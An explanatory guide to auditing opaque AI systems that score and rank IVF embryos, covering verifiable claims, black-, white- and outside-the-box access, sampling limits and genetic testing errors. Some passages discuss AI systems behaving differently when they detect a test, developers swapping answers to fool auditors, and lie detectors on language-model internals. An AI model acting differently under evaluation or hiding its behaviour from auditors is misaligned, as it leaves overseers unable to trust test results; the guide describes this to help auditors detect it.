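# How to audit an AI system for embryo selection when its decision process cannot be inspected

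## What the system decides and what its overseers cannot see

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic collects eggs from a patient, fertilises them in a laboratory, grows the embryos for several days and places one in the uterus. A cycle that goes well produces more embryos than the patient can use at once, so someone has to choose between them. For most of the history of IVF, embryologists (the laboratory scientists who handle eggs and embryos) made that choice by examining the embryos under a microscope. Software now does part of this work by scoring embryos from photographs, interpreting chromosome tests, and using an embryo's DNA to estimate its risk of disease in adult life.

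A selection system consists of the software, models and laboratory data that together score, rank or choose embryos. It is opaque when an auditor cannot examine how it turns inputs into outputs. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines whether stated claims about the system are true.

The auditor starts without a set of correct answers to check the system against. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one embryo from each of 100 cases. All ten agreed in only half of the cases. Such disagreement is the usual argument for using software, but it also means the auditor can't determine whether the software is right by comparing its choices with an expert's.

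### One patient, five blastocysts

This example uses an invented patient and invented numbers. She and her partner both carry a variant that causes cystic fibrosis, so they want a test for it. They have also paid for risk scores for a common adult disease.

Software can influence treatment before any embryo exists. FertilAI (2026) sells a program that predicts how many mature eggs a doctor would collect at each of several timings of the injection that triggers ovulation. The program only recommends a timing, but the timing affects every later step. Suppose the doctor retrieves twelve eggs. The laboratory injects a single sperm into each, and the next day an embryologist checks for two pronuclei, the sign of normal fertilisation, and finds them in nine eggs.

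The nine embryos go into a time-lapse incubator, which photographs them at short intervals while software measures when each cell divides. Image software can also guard against mix-ups. An embryology director told National Geographic that AI systems can confirm an embryo's identity at every step, whereas older systems would miss one that had moved within its dish. On day 3, software may also predict which embryos will become blastocysts by day 5. One such product, CHLOE Blast, bases its estimate on the video. Innolitics' *CHLOE BLAST*, a copy of the US device record, gives the product's purpose as helping embryologists choose among day-3 embryos that they already consider suitable. This patient's clinic waits for the blastocyst stage, which embryos reach five to seven days after fertilisation and which is the usual stage for biopsy, freezing or transfer. Five of the nine become blastocysts.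 The other four stop growing, and the laboratory discards them.

An embryologist now grades the five embryos by how far each has expanded and by the look of its two cell groups, the inner cell mass (which forms the fetus) and the trophectoderm (which forms the placenta). An image model also scores them, and the screen lists them by score. The embryologist then takes a few cells from each trophectoderm, puts them in tubes for a genetics laboratory and freezes the embryos until the results come back.

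| Embryo | Image score (0–10) | Chromosome test | Cystic fibrosis test | Polygenic risk of the adult disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.9 | Abnormal | Unaffected | Average |
| B | 8.1 | Normal | Unaffected | Average |
| C | 7.4 | Normal | Affected | Below average |
| D | 6.2 | Normal | Unaffected | Below average |
| E | 5.0 | No result | No result | No result |

The clinic sets A and C aside. E's status is unresolved, and the laboratory can either thaw it for a second biopsy or leave it until last. Of the remaining two, the image score favours B and the polygenic score favours D, so a person or a system has to choose between them before the clinic thaws one for transfer.

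The consequences of a mistake differ between these steps. As Dirican points out, when a patient uses frozen embryos one at a time, ranking changes only their order, so if B fails she can still use D. Order matters more for patients who give up after a failed transfer, and many do. A wrongly discarded embryo is gone, and no later outcome will reveal the error. An auditor with limited time should probably examine the cut-offs that remove embryos before the ranking.

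### What goes in, what comes out, and when anyone finds out

An image score is a number that a model gives an embryo from photographs or time-lapse video, meant to track its chance of implanting. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* (Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026) describes models that use a single frame, and so depend on its timing and quality, and models that use the whole video, and so depend on the make of incubator. It also describes models that predict the grade an embryologist would give and others that predict a fetal heartbeat, a normal chromosome count or a live birth, so two scores on the same scale may stand for different things. After the clinic transfers an embryo, a pregnancy test gives the first result in about two weeks, an ultrasound scan can show a heartbeat a few weeks later, and a birth takes about nine months.

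Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A) checks an embryo for an abnormal number of chromosomes. The laboratory copies and sequences DNA from biopsied cells. Software then compares the quantity of DNA from each chromosome with what a normal embryo would give, and uses a threshold to turn the comparison into a call of normal, abnormal, sometimes a mixture, or no result. A clumsy biopsy can damage the embryo, and Dirican notes that a result may not match the embryo's actual chromosomal makeup. If the clinic transfers the embryo, a miscarriage, a prenatal test or a birth tests the call within weeks or months, but if the clinic discards it, the call usually goes untested. Some models try to predict chromosomal abnormalities from images, without a biopsy. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's committee opinion *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory*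 (2026) puts the accuracy in the largest study of these models at 60 to 75 per cent.

PGT-M, the test for monogenic (single-gene) disease, looks for a variant the family already knows about, such as one that causes cystic fibrosis or sickle cell disease. The laboratory usually needs the parents' DNA as well as the embryo's. It classifies the embryo as affected, carrier or clear. A test in pregnancy or at birth can confirm the genotype within months, although some single-gene diseases, such as Huntington's, appear only in middle age. The PGT-M result is the easiest of the four outputs to audit, because the question is narrow and a second laboratory can check the answer.

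PGT-P, the test for polygenic scores, estimates disease risk or a trait from many small genetic effects at once. The score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of one variant that the embryo carries, and each w is the weight that researchers estimated for that variant, mostly from studies of adults. There may be thousands of terms. The company then converts S into a figure parents can understand, typically a lifetime risk or a position relative to the population. Sam Trejo, a Princeton sociologist, warns in Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that accuracy varies greatly from trait to trait. It may not be clear until the 2080s whether a person born from an embryo transferred in 2026 develops heart disease, and by then the company, the clinic and the auditor will no longer be involved.

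### Why the inside stays closed

The polygenic score has the simplest arithmetic of these outputs, but it can still be opaque. Anyone with the weights and the embryo's genotype could recompute it in a spreadsheet, but if the company withholds the weights, nobody outside it can check which variants it counted or which studies it relied on. Live Science reports Trejo's complaint that little compels companies to disclose those studies. Because this opacity comes from company secrecy, a contract or a regulator could quickly end it by requiring disclosure.

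Complexity is harder to fix than secrecy. Older time-lapse algorithms used a handful of measured events, such as when the embryo reached five cells, and an embryologist could read and dispute their rules. A deep neural network passes raw pixels through many layers of adjustable numbers, few of which correspond to anything an embryologist would name. Maresca and colleagues class these networks as black boxes, unlike linear models and decision trees, where a reader can see what each variable contributed. Even with every number in the network, an auditor might be unable to explain why one embryo scored above another. Commercial image scores tend to be both secret and complex, so an auditor who is told that "the model is a black box" should ask which of the two the vendor means.

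A system can also be opaque because it has several parts and nothing records how their outputs were combined. For the invented patient, one company supplies the image score, a genetics laboratory supplies the chromosome call, and a third firm supplies the polygenic score. A rule, another model or a software agent then merges them. Even if each part is well documented, no one can explain the choice of D over B without a log of how much weight the merging step gave each input. The merging step may also exclude embryos with missing data. E has no polygenic score because its biopsy failed, so a step that accepts only complete records would never consider it. An audit that checked each component separately could miss this exclusion.

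At present, people mostly combine the evidence themselves. The Fertility Institute of San Diego's *San Diego Clinic Becomes Region’s Only Clinic Using Precision IVF* (2026), a promotional release, describes physicians reading an image score alongside PGT-A results and the patient's circumstances. A physician's reasoning also leaves few traces, but an auditor can ask the physician to explain it.

### How a good-looking choice can have a bad cause

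Suppose the system returns embryo B, a choice most embryologists would find reasonable. This is very weak evidence about the system, because only B and D were eligible and a coin toss would have returned B half the time. A model that recognises healthy development would return B, but so would one that favours sharp photographs or one that imitates the choices the clinic's senior embryologist made last year.

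If the clinics with the best results in a training set also own the newest microscopes, a model can raise its measured accuracy on data pooled from many clinics by learning to recognise the microscope from the photographs. This doesn't help it choose among five sibling embryos photographed with one instrument. The mother's age can have the same effect. Maresca and colleagues list a model that takes maternal age as an input alongside the video. Age does predict pregnancy, but it can't help rank the five embryos because they all have the same mother.

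How far this happens in commercial products is uncertain. In a review, Dirican lists a ranking model tested across several US clinics as sensitive to the quality of the imaging hardware. Dirican finds iDAScore, an image score from Vitrolife, more reassuring because its results correlate strongly with the known timings of embryo development, which suggests that the model learned recognisable biology and not the quirks of particular clinics. The correlation is evidence that the score reflects biology, but the model could also be responding to other things, such as the camera.

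Embryologists' past choices can influence the model through its training labels. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine warns that labels based on individual judgement, such as manual grades, can carry bias and inconsistency into the model. Maresca and colleagues report that a network sorting blastocysts into high and low quality reached an accuracy of almost 97 per cent, while another that tried to separate viable from non-viable embryos reached 64 per cent. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but reproducing a human grade seems much easier than predicting what an embryo will do. Outcome labels do not entirely remove the problem. Of the 115,832 embryos in the dataset for iDAScore's first version, 14,644, about one in eight, were transfers with a known outcome, and people had chosen those embryos for transfer.

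The system may also select on criteria that nobody asked for. Trejo notes that some of the apparent genetic effects in polygenic scores reflect where people live and their social circumstances, because people who are genetically alike tend to share both. Parents who choose on such a score may be selecting partly for genetic markers of where people live. The software's merging step may also use sex, height and eye colour if the genetics company's file includes them with disease risk and nothing blocks those columns. D would still look like a sensible choice because its disease risk is below average.

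### What clinics use in 2026

Image scores are ordinary commercial products. The FDA cleared Alife Health's Embryo Predict for use in the US in May 2026 (FDA, 2026). According to Alife Health (2026), it analyses blastocysts that the embryologist has already judged suitable and provides additional information when there are several. Alife Health (2026) announced that a second large clinic network was installing it by July. The instructions for CHLOE Blast are stricter about sequence, and the summary reproduced by Innolitics says that embryologists should look at the score only after completing their own assessment.

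The American Society for Reproductive Medicine sees the present advantage of AI grading only in laboratory workflow, yet it suggests in the same document that staff might "defer grading to the AI model", which would give the model a larger role than using its score as a second opinion. The largest randomised trial of an image score did not show that the score was as good as standard grading.

Genetic selection is a separate market, in which Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus sell polygenic embryo selection, mostly to patients in the United States. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, Nucleus says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including intelligence.

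The most ambitious development is the automated laboratory. Conceivable Life Sciences, a New York company, is building one called AURA. Bloomberg's *Conceivable Wants Embryo-Making Robots to Transform IVF Industry* (2026) describes it as a 17-foot robotic assembly line with six stations. Chavez-Badiola and colleagues published the first peer-reviewed clinical evidence on the platform in *Human Reproduction* in February 2026, and Dirican gives a detailed account of it.

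The pilot involved 11 patients at a clinic in Guadalajara, Mexico, between April and October 2024. Eight used donor eggs. Three connected machines prepared the sperm, found the eggs and stripped away their surrounding cells, then selected a sperm for each egg, immobilised it and injected it. The team sent some of each patient's eggs through the machines and had embryologists handle the rest by hand, under identical culture conditions. Comparing sibling eggs removes the effect of most differences between patients.

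| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs fertilised | 45 of 70 (64.3%) | 47 of 58 (81%) |
| Usable blastocysts per fertilised egg | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 28 of 47 (59.6%) |

Because the two losses compound, the machines turned only 27 per cent of eggs into usable blastocysts, compared with 48 per cent for the embryologists. Twelve transfers from the automated arm led to five live births, but Dirican's account gives no birth rate for the manual arm. Conceivable sponsored the study, its own people were among the authors, and the clinic had ties to the company. The authors claimed only feasibility, and the results support the claim that the machines can produce embryos that become healthy babies. The pilot has little bearing on embryo selection, because the automated steps stopped at injection and the machines selected only sperm.

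Larger studies are under way. Conceivable Life Sciences' *Automation of the In Vitro Fertilization Laboratory* is a registered single-arm study of 150 participants in which staff remove one egg in four at random for standard care and AURA handles the rest through to freezing. Conceivable Life Sciences' *Automation of Oocyte and Embryo Vitrification* is a British pilot of robotic freezing alone. The clinic group IVI RMA (2026) plans to install AURA in a US clinic in 2027 and says continuing pilots have treated more than 100 patients. Conceivable Life Sciences (2026) stresses that embryologists supervise the platform and says that every cycle feeds a proprietary data system meant to improve outcomes. An auditor would want to know whether the software therefore changes between patients.

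### Advising and managing

Almost every system in clinical use only advises. It produces a score, and a person who has seen the embryo weighs that score against other factors and decides. Dirican observes that the software fertility doctors use settled into this pattern over two decades, while laboratory automation is gradually moving from advising to acting.

A system that manages selection would also decide which embryos to biopsy, order the tests, apply the cut-offs, weigh the image score against the genetic results and present the doctor with one embryo. For the invented patient, the screen would show D. The system would have eliminated A, C and E earlier, perhaps without anyone having looked at them, and there would be no independent human assessment to compare with the result.

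No public evidence shows a clinic running genetic selection in this way. The managing system is extrapolated from parts that exist separately, and so are the claims about how it would fail. The closest case is a 2025 birth that followed an operator injecting eggs by remote control. The Express Tribune reported that an AI model then chose the two embryos for transfer, both from the automated group. The newspaper says all eight eggs became embryos, but Dirican counts seven fertilised eggs and four usable blastocysts, which would have left the model fewer embryos to choose from. Neither account mentions genetic selection.

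There are reasons to prepare for AI that works without embryologists, though it may not come soon. Conceivable Life Sciences has registered "Autonomy" as the primary endpoint of its 150-patient study. But its co-founder, Alejandro Chavez-Badiola, says in Live Science's *World's first baby conceived with remotely operated, 'automated IVF' has been born* that a human will always be part of the process. The embryologist Mina Alikani, in Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?*, does not think the evidence shows that AI can replace embryologists' judgement.

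A clinic using an advisory tool can also drift into letting it manage selection. Maresca and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's ranking, particularly when it seems accurate and only partly makes sense. If staff accept the top-ranked embryo every time, the tool is in effect managing selection. The auditor therefore needs to find out how often staff depart from the ranking and whether they write down their own choice before they see it, since the product label provides neither fact.

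## Stating the claims to be tested and the access to ask for

Vendors and clinics tend to call a selection system "safe" or "validated". An auditor cannot test either word directly, because each covers several claims that can fail separately. Suppose the genetics laboratory swaps the tubes from the invented patient's embryos C and D. C, which is affected by cystic fibrosis, now appears free of it, and the software may rank C first while working exactly as its developer intended. Or suppose the laboratory makes no mistakes and the image score predicts well, but the merging step ranks D above C because of a forgotten rule that favours one sex. A study of the image score's accuracy would detect neither problem.

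*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of a system and treating the result as true of the whole. The paper is about companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but a clinic makes the same mistake if it relies on a well-tested image score and never examines the merging step.

### Six claims

Six narrower claims cover most of what a clinic means by "safe". The last column of the table uses three levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documents, logs and the developer's test results.

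| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory data are right | Retests by a second laboratory; samples with known results; records tracing each tube to its embryo | Outside-the-box: laboratory records and raw data. The model itself doesn't matter here |
| The score predicts what it claims to predict | Scores saved before transfer, compared with later results, among sibling embryos where possible | Black-box, plus the clinic's outcome records and enough about the training data to exclude embryos the model has already seen |
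| Using the system does no worse than current practice | A randomised trial against current practice | Ordinary use of the product, plus the trial's protocol and full results |
| The ranking follows the parents' stated aims and the law, and nothing else | Records altered in one respect, such as sex; the merging rule and its list of inputs; logs of past rankings | Black-box to find a breach. Outside-the-box to argue that there is none, and white-box too if a neural network does the merging |
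| Results repeat | The same file submitted twice; two photographs of one embryo taken minutes apart | Black-box |
| The deployed version is the tested one | Version records; a fixed set of cases run during the audit and again in the clinic | Black-box, plus version records |

It makes sense to check the version first, because if the clinic runs different software from what the auditor tested, the evidence on prediction, ranking and repeatability no longer applies to its patients. The auditor also needs the records, because running a fixed set of cases twice can expose a change but can't rule one out. Two versions may agree on every case in the set and differ on others.

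Each claim still needs more precise wording. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim, a scope (the parts of the system the audit covers) and criteria for judging whether the evidence supports the claim. "The image score is consistent" is too vague to test. A testable version, with invented numbers, would be "For day-5 blastocysts in this clinic's incubators, when version 3.2 scores two photographs of the same embryo taken ten minutes apart, the scores are within 0.3 points of each other in at least 99 out of 100 pairs."

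The auditor can't test the claim about the parents' aims either until somebody writes those aims down. If nobody asked the invented patient whether she cares more about the chance of pregnancy than the risk of the adult disease, then B and D both satisfy her aims, and the auditor has no standard for checking the ranking.

Wording also determines whether sampling can settle a claim. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write a requirement as a quantity g(f), calculated from the system f, that must not exceed zero. Take the claim that the system discards embryos at similar rates for two groups of patients:

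g(f) = |discard rate in group 1 − discard rate in group 2| − η

Here η is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. A discard rate is an average, so a sample can estimate it, and a larger sample estimates it better. The claim that an embryo's sex never affects its rank looks different:

g(f) = the largest change in any embryo's rank when only its recorded sex changes

Testing can refute this claim with one counterexample but cannot prove it, because the largest change may occur in a case nobody tried. The claim about the parents' aims takes this form because it includes the words "and nothing else", which make it the hardest of the six to support.

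### What the access labels cover

The labels come from software testing, except for "outside-the-box", which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) introduced. The paper treats outside-the-box access as separate from the other levels. An auditor with every weight in an image model might still not know which clinics supplied the embryos, and one with the full training records might never have run the model. The paper also describes grey-box access, in which the auditor sees some of the internals, such as the activity of certain layers.

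*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean access to a deployed system's logs and configuration but not to the model's weights or training data. The typical holder of this access is an organisation that uses another company's model. A fertility clinic is in this position. It may already have the score history, software settings, update notices and transfer outcomes, so the auditor should ask the clinic for these before negotiating with the vendor. Because authors define the access labels differently, an audit report is clearer if it lists the items the auditor saw.

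### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They say an auditor can submit only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which are relevant, so the audit misses unusual failures. They add that queries cannot separate a system's components, so the final ranking would not show which component put D ahead of B. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

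White-box access gives the auditor stronger tools. For a model that scores images, an auditor with the weights can calculate how changing each pixel affects the score, and use this to find the small changes to a photograph that move the score most. Without the weights, the auditor has to search for those changes by trial and error.

The auditor can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could recover a user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any collection of transcripts without it. The same test could help check whether an image score depends on the make of microscope. If the make can't be recovered from the network's internal activity, the score is unlikely to depend on it. Recovering it would prove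 less, because a network can carry information that it doesn't use. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and still developing.

They also point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. A polygenic score may allow a strong assumption because it is a weighted sum. If the company reports the raw sum S, an auditor can raise one variant's count from 0 to 1, resubmit the file and read that variant's weight from the change in S. Recovering a 5,000-variant score completely would take 5,001 queries. A company that keeps its weights secret will probably restrict such queries too, and many companies report only a rounded lifetime risk. Still, black-box access is more useful for a simple formula than for a deep network, which has no comparable shortcut.

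Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the minimum every auditor should have, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. They compare it with seeing the training data, the training procedure, or the model's architecture without its weights. None of these shows how the trained model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. Querying the trained model gives evidence about the model that will be used for patients.

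They list four advantages of auditing by query. Queries expose little of the company's intellectual property or private data. Queries also let the auditor test situations that haven't yet arisen, including before release. The same audit works on different products, and still works after a developer changes the architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their form. Software answers thousands of queries cheaply, whereas a human panel tires and can misreport its preferences.

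Cen and Alur go further and say that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the copy that answers the auditor is the one that scores patients' embryos and it treats the auditor's cases and the patients' cases alike. They leave protection against manipulation to later work. They also accept that auditors cannot learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from queries, and that some audits need more access. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since Casper and colleagues deny that queries are sufficient, while Cen and Alur say that they are necessary. They still disagree about how often an auditor needs more than queries, which depends on the claim being tested.

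Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much each could see. In one experiment, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 generally cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas access to internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another experiment, a simulated developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input from the one submitted, and the auditor had to spot the swaps. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured success by AUC, here the probability that the auditor rates a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries it made. Seeing the raw score behind the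 answer added 0.08 on average, and seeing internal layers added more.

These classifiers had five inputs and learned from synthetic data, so the numbers won't carry over to a network that reads time-lapse video. The pattern is still plausible and fits the difference between averages and maxima. More cases would probably help an auditor more than access to the weights when the question is whether a system discards one group's embryos more often. An auditor who suspects that the system's answers are not genuine needs deeper access to the system.

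More access is not always better, either. In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on the internal activity of language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged an AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. If a vendor offers an internal monitor as proof that its system is sound, the auditor should ask which faults the developer used to build it.

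### When the vendor refuses the weights

In most embryo audits, an auditor can answer more of the questions in the table from material about the model than from its weights, so a refusal to share the weights is not the worst obstacle. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to work on it, and grades the information as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. The paper is about large general-purpose models, but an auditor can use these distinctions to negotiate, because a vendor that won't share the weights may still agree to provide documents and time.

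The auditor should first ask for a description of the training data, covering the number of embryos, the clinics and years they came from, the incubators and microscopes used to photograph them, and the patients' ages. It should also explain how the developer labelled embryos that were never transferred. For a polygenic score, the equivalent is the list of source studies and the ancestry of their participants. According to the editorial *Machine Learning for Health*, missing details such as the type of measuring device often prevent auditors from finding out what degrades a model's performance. Without such details, an auditor would not notice that an embryo model had learned to recognise microscopes. The auditor can use the description to choose which cases to submit to the finished model, though it can't show how that model behaves.

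Version records should give the date of each release, what changed, which tests the developer repeated and which cut-offs moved. They should also show whether the software keeps learning from new cases between releases. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusion name the model version and settings it is based on, and that it expire when these change materially. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need continued access to the same version, even after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the evaluation.

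Vendors are likely to resist handing over failed tests, which may be the most useful documents they have. A vendor that tests its score at eight clinics and publishes only the best three results can mislead even if every published number is accurate. The least it can offer is a signed statement about its internal results. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A fuller disclosure would include methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the fullest would include complete internal reports. For a product that removes embryos from consideration, the auditor should ask for the complete reports and treat a bare statement as very weak evidence.

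The vendor can also provide a supervised test environment, in which the model stays on the vendor's servers while the auditor runs tests. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that would let an auditor run even white-box procedures without being able to copy the weights. They also describe a secure room at the developer's premises as an alternative, and nuclear inspectors already work on site in this way. The arrangement has to protect the auditor as well as the vendor, and Brundage and colleagues want the environment to stop the company from watching or influencing the tests. The technology is still young. Brundage and colleagues report that PySyft, a system for mutually protected testing, has had trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in production.

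Auditors also need to negotiate for enough time. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they find mainly obvious faults. They cite a European code of practice for general-purpose AI that treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

A clinic has the most leverage before it buys, so the purchase contract is the natural place to write down what the clinic and the vendor will each supply for an audit. In *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), Liu, Glocker and colleagues propose that developers and users share responsibility for safety monitoring and auditing. Regulators may have legal powers to compel more access. If the vendor still refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. In practice, the auditor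 reports that the claim lacks support and names the document the vendor withheld. Spelling this out may also prevent later disputes, since *Access Denied* (2025) attributes disputes over the methods of past audits largely to low access.

The depth of access limits what an audit can conclude. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks querying the system, takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. Only the highest level is meant to withstand determined deception, and they consider it infeasible today. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that even the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for a frontier AI company. Auditing a system that scores embryo images should cost far less, but a single clinic may still need to share the expense with others.

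### What 300 clean tests establish

Before counting results, the auditor has to decide whether to presume that the system complies. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from an assumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The choice of assumption matters because the test can reject it but can never confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance, a vendor gains by withholding evidence, since the presumption then stands, whereas presuming noncompliance gives the vendor a reason to disclose. New York City requires "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring software, but Cen and Alur point out that the law doesn't specify which assumption the auditor should start from.

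Presuming non-compliance suits embryo selection better, since a wrongly discarded embryo leaves no evidence behind. Suppose the auditor starts from the assumption that the system fails in at least 1 per cent of cases, submits 300 cases drawn at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300 this comes to 0.049. A system that failed 1 per cent of the time would produce such a clean run slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor can reject the assumption at the usual threshold. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate:

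p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 cases, the limit is 0.99 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a good approximation of the limit. The table shows these limits alongside the chance of catching a fault that affects 1 case in 10,000.

| Random cases, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 fault would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1% |
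| 300 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

Random testing can therefore set an upper limit on the rate of common faults with a reasonable number of embryos, but it is close to useless for rare faults. A test of 300 embryos would have a 97 per cent chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault. A good chance of catching it would take about 30,000 embryos, or 6,000 patients with five blastocysts each. A product that scored 200,000 embryos a year would make the mistake about 20 times a year.

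The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which sibling embryos often are not. If a fault affects all of a patient's embryos, perhaps because it comes from one badly lit incubator chamber, 300 embryos from 60 patients count as roughly 60 cases, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to nearly 5. The auditor must also be able to recognise a failure. An auditor can do this when testing whether a score repeats or a genotype matches a second laboratory's result, but usually not when testing whether the system chose the best embryo, because nobody learns what the others would have become.

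Testing more claims raises the chance of wrongly passing at least one. If six independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of passing a system that should fail, the chance of at least one wrong pass can reach 26 per cent. Rerunning the same test after each correction similarly adds chances for a wrong pass, so the auditor should report the number of attempts as well as the final clean result.

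Even a very large random sample can miss a deliberate fault. An accidental fault occurs at some rate among ordinary cases, which a random sample can estimate, but the person who writes a deliberate rule decides when it applies. A vendor might have added a preference for one sex at the request of a single overseas client and left it in the software, active only for records with that client's settings. Random cases from another clinic would not reveal the rule, whether the auditor drew 300 or 30,000. The auditor could find it by reading the merging code or by submitting cases designed to trigger it.

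### Test cases that look routine

All of this assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as it does with a patient. Some AI systems behave differently when they detect a test, as Charnock and colleagues warn about evaluations of language models. An image model that turns one photograph into one number seems unlikely to do this. A software agent that reads patient files, orders tests and manages the whole selection would be more likely to. Staff at a genetics laboratory may also handle a tube with unusual care if they know it came from the auditor.

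Test cases should therefore look like routine ones. They should arrive through the clinic's usual account, file formats and hours, with complete patient records and in sibling groups of ordinary size. A batch of 300 unrelated embryos sent on a Sunday night would be easy to recognise as a test. The vendor and the laboratory should agree in advance to unannounced tests, but should not be told when they will happen. The auditor should withhold the correct answers from both and use new cases each time, because the developer may have added the old ones to its training data.

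Disguising the test records means a fictitious result could end up in a real patient's chart. Someone at the clinic needs to hold a sealed list of these records and remove them before any doctor acts on them, and no decision about a real embryo should depend on a test. To check the disguise, the auditor can give a mixed batch to an embryologist who wasn't involved and ask which cases are tests. If the embryologist does much better than guessing, the software might also be able to tell them apart. The auditor can also run an announced batch of similar cases alongside the disguised one. If the error rates clearly differ, the auditor should rely on the disguised batch and ask the vendor to explain the difference.

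## Checking the genetic data before checking the model

An auditor should check the genetics laboratory's data before testing the model, because even software that works perfectly will rank embryos wrongly if the data is wrong. Errors can enter at every step between the embryo and the file the software receives, and some can't be detected from that file.

### How a few cells become a result

An embryologist uses a laser to open the shell around the blastocyst and removes a few cells from the trophectoderm. *Embryo ploidy outcomes of PGT-M+PGT-A compared with PGT-A alone* reports biopsies of 3 to 10 cells. These cells may differ from the rest of the embryo, because chromosomes sometimes separate unevenly when cells divide after fertilisation. Geneticists call an embryo mosaic if it contains both chromosomally normal and abnormal cells. A biopsy of a mosaic embryo may contain only one kind,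 in which case the result shows no sign of mosaicism even though the laboratory has read the cells correctly.

The embryologist next moves the cells into a labelled tube, a step called tubing. Dirican describes biopsy and tubing as tasks that depend heavily on the operator's skill and that developers of laboratory automation have largely neglected. If the cells miss the tube, the laboratory reports no result, so the error is visible. Swapping two tubes is harder to notice because both results look ordinary but belong to the wrong embryos.

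Foreign DNA can also get into the tube from staff, another embryo or the mother's cells that surround the egg. The clinic in *Association between single euploid embryo transfer and pregnancy outcomes* washes its pipettes after each biopsy to prevent this. Maternal DNA in a male embryo's sample strengthens the X-chromosome signal and weakens the Y, and it can make an abnormal chromosome count look closer to normal. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy* (Bacal, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a conference report of DNA from outside the embryo in 0.44 per cent of nearly 50,000 biopsies. One clinic's rate was 7.7 per cent, so an auditor needs the figure for the clinic under audit.

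A few cells hold too little DNA to sequence, so the laboratory first copies it many times. If an embryo inherited different versions of a gene from its parents, the copying may pick up only one, an error called allele dropout. The embryo then appears to have inherited the same version twice. If one parent has Huntington's disease and the harmful version drops out, an affected embryo appears free of the disease. *Case Report*, an account of one family at risk of an inherited eye disease, gives an average dropout rate of 4.35 per cent and treats anything under 10 per cent as acceptable. *Clinical application of an Asian Screening Array-based preimplantation genetic testing workflow* calls it indispensable to read the markers around the gene as well, because of dropout. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so the markers show which parental copy the embryo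 received even if the gene drops out.

The chromosome test estimates the number of copies of each chromosome by counting a sparse sample of DNA fragments. A normal embryo has two of each (apart from the sex chromosomes). If a fraction f of the biopsied cells have an extra copy, the average in the sample is

copies = 2 + f

If two cells out of five have an extra chromosome 21, the average is 2.4 copies. Laboratories call this an intermediate copy number, and many report the embryo as mosaic. But uneven copying or chance variation in the counts can also produce 2.4 from five normal cells, and contamination with normal DNA can produce it from five abnormal ones.

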